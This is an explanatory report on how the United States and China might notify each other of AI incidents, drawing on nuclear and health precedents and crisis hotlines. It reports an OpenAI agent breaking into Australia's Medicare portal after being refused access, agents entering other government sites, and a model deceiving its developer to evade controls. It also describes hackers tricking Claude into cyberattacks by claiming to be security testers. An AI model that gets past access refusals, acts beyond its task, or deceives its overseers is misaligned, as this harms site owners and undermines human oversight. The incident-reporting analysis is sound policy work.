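On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent "scaled the fence" after the portal refused it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

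Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show where the time went:

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June (still 18 June in the United States) | |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
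| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only by searching billions of past test and training runs. It then sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact as low. Norway had the same problem when its notice of a 1995 rocket launch reached Russia but not the radar crew.

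Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

Marles first said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Waiting for a complete account would have delayed a notice by months, so an early notice should say that the sender expects to correct it.

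### If the portal had been Chinese

Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's statistics portal on 18 June, and Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to American servers in early July. The investigators ask the US government for an explanation. American officials check with their agencies and with OpenAI, which won't find the breach until August. The officials then sincerely deny that any American organisation was involved.

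When OpenAI finds the breach five weeks later, the American officials' denial looks like a lie. If they had said they were still checking, they could have updated their answer without losing credibility. By August, China might also have expelled diplomats or broken into an American system in return.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email. If a Chinese victim were as unlikely to find a breach, the company responsible could be tempted to say nothing to China, and the US government might agree if it feared the reaction. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. With so many people informed, an attempt to leave out only the Chinese victims would probably leak.

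Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI and complained about the delay. Australia's response is a poor guide to how China would respond, because Australia is an American ally and its leaders had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how China or the United States would convince the other that an intrusion by agents was not deliberate.

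### GTG-1002, a deliberate attack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

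According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. People also chose the targets, which makes the campaign very different from the Hugging Face incident. But the two would have looked similar to a victim who saw only stolen credentials and an agent rapidly searching its databases.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts, warning victims and working with the authorities. It published a report two months after it detected the attack. If the attribution to the Chinese state was right, Beijing would already have known about the operation, and an early notice would only have shown the hackers how much Anthropic had discovered.

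China did not accept the attribution. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report but condemned "accusations made without evidence". The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect its methods, but outsiders could not check its claim.

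A notification channel should keep out arguments about blame. But a rule that excludes deliberate attacks from the channel doesn't help officials in the first few hours, when they don't know whether an incident is an attack. They need to be able to report an unexplained intrusion without first deciding who was behind it.

### Three earlier duties to notify

States have already agreed to notify each other about nuclear incidents, nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease:

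| Agreement | What triggers a notice | How fast | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement (United States and Soviet Union, 1971) | An unexplained nuclear incident, or unidentified objects on warning systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | Incidents that the notifying side thinks carry no risk of war |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" | Nuclear weapons, and accidents that affect only one country |
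| International Health Regulations (2005) | A yes to at least two of four questions | Within 24 hours of an assessment | Events that do not threaten public health |

The 1971 agreement covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also had to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement had no end date, and the two governments promised to consult on questions that arose.

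Its most useful idea for AI is the duty to report unidentified objects, which falls on the country that sees them even if the other country is responsible for them. An equivalent rule for AI would require China to tell the United States about an unexplained agent in a Chinese network before accusing anyone. American officials could then pass the times and network addresses to the main developers, which would search their own records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have found the breach in much less than the 54 days it took if Australia had noticed the agent and reported it this way.

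A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) opened for signature within five months.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn any country that may be physically affected by an accident, either directly or through the IAEA. Two of its rules would suit AI well. A government has to report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as at its own facilities. Its first report also only has to include the data it has at the time, and it adds more later. Kwon reached the same conclusion after the Medicare breach.

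The convention's list of covered facilities includes reactors, fuel plants and waste stores, but not nuclear weapons. States found it easier to agree on civilian accidents than on military secrets. An AI agreement would probably also be limited at first, covering the agents of commercial developers but not those of intelligence agencies, whose intrusions a rival would find most alarming.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event meets the criteria for notification. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply. Governments therefore have less incentive to hide an outbreak that journalists or doctors are likely to reveal.

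The regulations have no penalty for silence or delay. According to the WHO's timeline, its staff found a Wuhan health authority's statement about unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials provided it on 3 January 2020. A government may also delay because it fears other countries will close their borders to its people and goods.

### Four questions about an AI incident

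The health regulations don't require officials to measure the danger exactly. Their four questions cover the harm itself, how unusual the event is, whether it may spread and how other governments may react. An AI version could keep all four:

| Question in the health regulations | Version for AI | The Medicare breach | The same breach in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Has the incident caused serious harm, or could it soon? | No | No |
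| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is this behaviour unusual or unexpected for such a system? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Has it reached systems in another country, or could it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Could another government mistake it for an attack and retaliate? | Probably not | Yes |

Two yes answers require a notice, so the Medicare breach qualifies even though its impact was low. If the clock had started on 12 August, the health regulations would have required a notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. They would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because no one had found the breach yet.

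The test's results would also change as such incidents became more common. Soon it may no longer be unusual for an agent to break into a minor website. A breach like Australia's would then get only one yes, for crossing a border, and would no longer require a notice. The Chinese case would still get two, because the risk of retaliation would remain.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer because officials have to guess how a rival will interpret an event. They may underestimate the rival's suspicion because they know their own side meant no harm. When in doubt, they should answer yes, since an unnecessary message has little downside.

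Experts differ on which AI incidents would warrant telling a rival. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh count an event as an incident only if it endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would meet only Triolo's threshold.

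Reporting only severe incidents would spare officials many messages, but it would miss small events that a suspicious government could misread, as well as warnings of worse to come. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* avoids missing such warnings by treating a near miss as grounds for an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that matters to other countries or developers. For other incidents, its framework rates harm on a five-level scale, then considers whether the incident could spread across borders or cause irreversible harm abroad. The framework suits a general international alert, but the four questions are quicker to answer in a crisis between two governments.

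### A government can pass on only what it knows

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia. During that time, the US government could have warned Australia only if OpenAI or someone else had told American officials. Triolo therefore argues that before the United States and China can agree on when to notify each other, both need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

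The existing rules differ in what they cover:

| Place | Who has to report, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models: loss of control or stolen weights that lead to death or injury, catastrophic harm, and some cases of models deceiving their developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
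| European Union | Developers of the most capable models: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| China (since November 2025) | Operators of computer networks: cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |

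The EU's code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 for most other serious harm. These limits apply to first reports, and developers add details later.

China's reporting deadlines, set in hours by its cybersecurity rules, are the shortest, but these rules apply mainly to the operator of a network that suffers an incident. It's unclear whether they would require a Chinese company to tell Beijing if its AI agent entered an American port's computers. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This shows official concern about AI emergencies, but the plan organises the government's response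 and doesn't set the reporting deadlines.

California's law covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but it probably would not have required a report of the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was injured. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skills, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way. Reports under the law also go to a state emergency office, not to the federal officials who would speak to Beijing.

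Even a strict deadline would remove only part of the delay. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to the US government on the day it recorded the breach, and US officials had called the Australian government at once, the call would still have come 54 days after the agent got in. To shorten the rest of the delay, companies would need to search their agents' records much sooner. That can be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to help review old records for such incidents.

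Mandatory reports also miss events that nobody thought to put in the law. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and finds that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each have limitations when used alone. For AI, the law could require companies to report break-ins and loss of control, while staff and outside researchers could report near misses without fear of punishment. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome this.

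Officials also have to understand what a company tells them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Services Australia had a working process for checking software flaws, but the agency gave the breach a low rating because it based the rating on technical damage. Its security chief did not contact Australia's AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked him about it on 19 September.

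### A voluntary channel run by civilians

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed a way for the United States and China to exchange reports of AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh published its provisional recommendations after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Four months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said it was still unclear whether the text defined an incident.

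Under the IAPS proposal, officials would use the channel only to exchange factual, technical information, not to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. The channel would cover risks both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Other mechanisms would deal with attacks that one side clearly attributed to the other's government.

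The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think political disputes are more likely to disrupt military ones.

One sensible framework for using the channel would have three tiers: a regular exchange about near misses, prompt notice of events that meet the four-question test, and continuous contact while an agent is still causing damage. These tiers build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Regular talks about minor events would also help officials get to know each other before a serious one.

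Notices would be voluntary, so neither government could accuse the other of a violation if it later found an unreported breach. But a voluntary system would be much easier to agree on than a binding one, and none of the three earlier agreements had an effective way to punish a government that kept quiet. A binding duty to report matters more inside each country, where a government can fine a company that hides an incident.

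*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, goes further and calls for a standing dialogue in which officials would also develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would help because first notices are often incomplete. Officials could also use them to build a record that no government has yet, of how often an apparent attack turned out to be a malfunction.

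### Admitting fault, revealing weaknesses and lying

Telling a rival about an accident can look like admitting fault. OpenAI faced calls for legal action after Australia announced the breach, and a government that told a rival about a similar accident might face demands for compensation or sanctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects a loss of 10 if it admits an accident and 100 if the rival discovers the accident and the cover-up. Silence then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the rivals agree to keep notices confidential and not to treat them as admissions of fault, the loss from telling might fall to 2, and silence would have the lower expected loss only when the chance of discovery was below 2%.

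Such an agreement would mainly help with smaller events, where a government might otherwise wait for its lawyers to approve every sentence before telling its rival. It wouldn't prevent public anger after a major accident.

Notices can also reveal weaknesses. If the United States reports that an AI agent escaped from a test network, China learns something about the agent's abilities and the developer's security. A useful first message can leave most of this out. The recipient needs to know when the intrusion began, which systems the agent reached, which network addresses it used, whether it is still active and whom to call. It doesn't need to know the model's design or how the agent escaped.

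A country that reports an unexplained intrusion takes a different risk, because it reveals what its defences can detect. It could send one or two network addresses first and keep the rest until it received a useful reply. That would protect its methods but slow the search for the agent's owner.

The hardest objection to answer is that a notice may be a lie. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were testing its defences. A government caught spying could tell its rival a similar story, and the rival might not have access to the records that would disprove it.

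A notice is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion. An attacker rarely reveals an operation that the victim hasn't noticed, because the victim would then remove the intruder. Suppose that accidents and attacks are equally likely at first, and that before discovery a government sends a notice in 50% of accidents but only 2% of attacks. A notice then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 96% (0.50 ÷ 0.52). Suppose also that after discovery, a government says the intrusion was accidental in 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks. That claim raises the probability from 50% to only 60% (0.90 ÷ 1.50).

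These figures are invented, and a government that knew the rule could sacrifice a minor operation to gain trust. A notice would be harder to fake if it listed every system the agent had entered, including some the victim had not found, and let the victim confirm that the intrusion had stopped. OpenAI's email to Australia was late, but it arrived before anyone there had noticed the breach, and it offered supporting evidence. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Between rival governments, the same delay could have made the explanation much less credible.

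## Crisis channels, from the 1963 hotline to the US-China AI channel

Even a prompt and honest notice does little good if the people who receive it can't act on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. A crisis channel, with named people at both ends, is meant to prevent such delays. The United States has had a direct line with Moscow since 1963 and with Beijing since 1998. The record of these two lines helps show what the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would need.

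### What an embassy cannot do

Embassies handle most communication between governments, and they do much of it better than a hotline could, because a diplomat can explain a position, judge how the other side takes it and look for a compromise. But embassies can be slow in an emergency. The foreign ministry drafts and encrypts a message, the embassy decodes and translates it, the ambassador asks for an appointment, and the official who grants it reports to a superior. Each step can take longer at night, when the people involved may be asleep.

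During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle, and that the embassy could only hope he rode straight back to the office. Khrushchev eventually had his acceptance of a settlement read on Radio Moscow because a broadcast would reach President Kennedy sooner than a diplomatic message.

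A crisis channel cuts out most of these steps. It also assures the recipient that the message is genuine, which matters more now that AI can imitate a leader's voice. And it keeps the exchange private, so neither leader has to posture for the public at home.

### The Moscow line in June 1967

The hotline that opened on 30 August 1963 carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. Written messages gave the recipient time to translate them properly and consult advisers, whereas leaders talking through interpreters could misunderstand each other or answer in haste. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they noticed such faults quickly.

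The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Johnson. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said the attack was a mistake. The United States sent planes from an aircraft carrier towards the ship. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could have taken this for an American intervention against Egypt, so Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate and asked him to inform those who needed to know. Kosygin passed the message to Cairo.

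A government whose AI agent had strayed into a rival's network would want to send a message like Johnson's, explaining the suspicious movement before the other side had to guess its purpose. But Johnson commanded the planes and knew why they were flying, while the government might not know why its agent had entered the network.

Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and the fighting ended that day. The hotline conveyed the threat as efficiently as the earlier reassurance, and it did not by itself make either leader more cautious. But it let Johnson respond to Kosygin's own words instead of an intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union might do.

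### Five or six messages a day

In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and the centres began work the following year. Duty officers, rather than leaders, use them to exchange the notices that arms agreements require, for example that a missile test is coming or that a bomber has moved to another base. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides sent about 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, which is five or six a day. Most follow a set format, which leaves little to translate or misread.

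This steady traffic keeps the link working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis line fails once every two years on average, perhaps because a named official changes jobs and nobody updates the list. Suppose also that only a test reveals the failure. If the two sides test the line once a year, it will be out of order about 21% of the time. With monthly tests this falls to 2%, and with hourly tests it is close to zero.

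The centres also kept working when relations between the two countries were at their worst in decades. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended New START and then stopped sending the notices the treaty required. But it said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. This was in Russia's own interest, since it did not want the United States to mistake a test for an attack.

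Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to cyber incidents in June 2013. They set up a direct voice line between the White House's cyber coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council, arranged for the two centres to pass on urgent questions, and asked technical teams to exchange data on malicious software. The United States first used the arrangement for a serious warning on 31 October 2016, when it told Russia to stop interfering in the coming presidential election. Russia denied any involvement. The message got through, but Obama and Putin had designed the link to clear up accidents and false suspicions, and American intelligence agencies had already concluded that the interference was deliberate.

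### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defence ministries a Defense Telephone Link since 2008. Many American officials have little faith in either. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's main adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room. The history mostly supports him, although the best-known stories involve several kinds of failure.

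On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to call China's president, Jiang Zemin, who refused to take a call until 14 May. Clinton had already apologised in public and by letter, so Jiang had an explanation and was refusing to discuss it.

The popular story that President Bush's calls to Jiang went unanswered in 2001 is less well supported. On 1 April an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days after they made an emergency landing. Detailed accounts of the crisis centre on the American embassy instead. Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone before an assistant foreign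 minister agreed to see him. Bush's government then negotiated through Prueher. The delay was a serious failure because the Americans needed an answer in the first few hours, but it does not show that Jiang ignored the presidential line.

China refused military talks with the United States in 2022 and 2023 as a matter of open policy. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between regional military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Contacts between the most senior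 officers resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

Two explanations fit these cases. Chinese officers and diplomats generally cannot discuss a crisis until the leadership has settled on a position, so a call early in a crisis may reach someone who isn't allowed to say anything. Some Chinese strategists also argue that crisis channels encourage the United States to operate ships and aircraft near China by making it safer. On that view, refusing to answer keeps the Americans careful.

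China does answer some calls. In October 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took both calls, and Milley told him that no attack was coming. Beijing talked when the call addressed its own fear, and refused when talking might have looked like accepting an American excuse. Six cases are a small sample, but if this pattern holds, Beijing would respond to an American AI agent damaging a Chinese hospital as it did to the crisis of 1999, by refusing to talk.

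An earlier US-China hotline for cybercrime cases also faded. Obama and Xi agreed to it in September 2015, but the law-enforcement talks that were supposed to support it lapsed after 2017.

### What a working channel needs

In a crisis, information has to travel quickly all the way from the event to the official who decides, and the communication line is often a small part of that route. After the Medicare breach, about 85 days passed before Australian staff noticed OpenAI's email. An instant connection would have saved only the last day and a half, less than 2% of the delay.

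The people at each end of a crisis channel have to understand AI incidents or know immediately whom to call. Services Australia received an accurate warning but rated it as a minor software flaw. A duty officer for AI incidents should be able to tell from a few log entries whether an agent is probably still active and which company could stop it.

Agreed message formats let those officers write before they fully understand what happened. They can complete a form with the few facts a first notice needs in minutes, while a free-form explanation to a rival government would probably need approval from lawyers and several agencies. Routine messages give the staff practice with the form and with each other, as they did in the risk reduction centres.

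Finally, a channel has to survive political quarrels, because governments need it most when relations are at their worst. A phone call fails if one side refuses to pick up, but a written notice can be useful without a reply, provided someone reads it. China's leaders could publicly refuse to speak to Washington after an incident while their technical staff quietly used the network addresses that Washington had sent. For Beijing in particular, a text link between duty desks seems more worthwhile than another phone line between leaders.

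### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* that both sides called the meeting constructive, and quoted a Washington analyst who valued it for opening a line of communication.

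The two delegations came to the meeting with different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which focused on safety, security and misuse. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's North America department, with support from technology agencies. Beijing seemed to treat AI much as it had earlier treated climate change, as an area where cooperation could steady the wider relationship. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American chip restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

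Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this diplomacy modest. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions that November, but the Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's presidency. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing. Both governments had sent generalist diplomats and security officials, and neither had an institution with both the skill to assess frontier models and the authority to act on its findings.

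Geopolitechs gives a simpler explanation, that the new Trump administration was lukewarm about the talks and cared more about chip exports. This seems the more direct cause, since even excellent staff could not have continued a dialogue the White House did not want. But institutions make such indifference less damaging. The risk reduction centre in Washington has outlasted every president since Reagan because it has its own office, staff and daily work.

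### The Beijing summit, after Claude Mythos

Interest revived in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that was almost too capable for METR's test. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a sudden jump in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices, partly to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi, but said they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing.

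Beijing treated the result as more definite. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Asia Society observes that Washington issued no matching statement.

The two sides were also inconsistent about the first meeting. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a Reuters story, cited two people briefed on plans for Bessent to lead talks in mid-September, but a White House official denied that any such meeting was planned. The exchange then took place within that month's trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the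 countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's second term.

One advantage of holding the AI talks alongside trade talks is that Bessent has the president's confidence. But Asia Society warns that the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy and that his small staff will be stretched. A breakdown over tariffs could also easily end the AI talks.

### Two texts for one agreement

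Trump and Xi announced their agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) summarizes its main points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same wording on AI as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes that wording beside the White House's version.

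| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Crisis channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
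| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |
| Military communication | Not among the points that Tulsa Today lists | A memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" |

Most of these differences are harmless. "Super intelligence" in the American text means AI of any kind, so both governments have probably agreed to the same channel. But an official who took the term literally could argue that a stray coding agent is too ordinary to cause an "SI incident". The governments could remove the doubt by defining the term in one sentence.

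ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two countries would speed up work on military communication, which deserves more attention than it received. If an AI agent disrupted a military network, officials would have to choose between the military line and the AI channel, and the announcements do not explain how the two would work together.

Both texts leave out almost everything that would make the channel usable, and the September 2026 announcement has too little detail for anyone to build it. The White House's commitment is a single sentence of 16 words. The 1963 memorandum on the Moscow line was also short, but its annex specified the cable route, the equipment at each end and how each country would supply its encryption material, which was enough for operators to build the line.

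### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent explained the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to use a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

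Bessent's word "serious" is the closest either government has come to saying what the channel is for, but he did not explain how serious an incident would have to be or who would decide.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, and the United States had not yet published its own account. On 20 November Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

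The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen with Bessent present, and either government could count that as the exchange promised for November. KJZZ and The Straits Times report no separate session of the dialogue and no new decision on the incident channel, which was still under development a week before the summit. As far as the public record to 21 November shows, the two countries agreed that they want guardrails but did not agree on any details.

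### How the channel measures up

| Condition | Best precedent | US-China AI channel, 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A direct text link between capitals | No published deadline for sending or answering |
| Technical staff | Risk reduction centres with officers on duty at all hours | No published office or contact |
| Agreed formats | Set forms for treaty notices | No published form or definition of an incident |
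| Routine use | Hourly tests, or several notices a day | No published test or message |
| Survival of quarrels | Russian launch notices after 2023 | Unknown, and the Geneva talks lapsed |

Officials may have settled some of this in private. But a secret procedure would lose much of its value, because AI companies would need to know where to send a report, and hospitals and network operators whom to ask for help.

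The staffing problem will be the hardest to solve quickly. Asia Society finds that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack that skill. In the United States, CAISI has the most testing expertise, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it has no power to issue orders. Its position is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. The Office of the National Cyber Director had tried to take the lead on frontier models, but Trump replaced its director after a series of technology outages, KJZZ reports.

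In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and security services have a stake in AI, and none is clearly responsible for evaluating the risks of frontier models. An American duty officer could therefore reach the foreign ministry promptly but wait days for it to find someone elsewhere in the government who could interpret the logs.

American officials would have to define the events worth reporting to China by their visible effects, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign network. They could not give China the test that American agencies are developing, under Trump's executive order of June 2026, to decide which models have cyber abilities that call for special review. The test is classified because publishing its limits could reveal what American cyber forces can do.

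Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks might be the easiest place to begin technical talks, because neither country wants such weapons to spread and American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. It considers cyber operations much more delicate because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. Yet the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare were both cyber incidents. Officials could reasonably start with biology, but a channel that excluded cyber incidents would have gone unused in 2026.

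### Who expects it to work

The US-China AI channel would work better with Paul Triolo's low trigger, an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website, than with a trigger of serious harm, which Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on. If staff could use the channel only for disasters, they might wait years to send their first real message and then have to do it without practice.

Chinese scholars who favour the channel mostly argue for modest, practical steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks, and wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, where Xiao is deputy director, also argues for keeping AI safety channels open during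 wider rivalry. American think tanks have made similar proposals. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged negotiators in September to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, which is close to the trigger the channel lacks.

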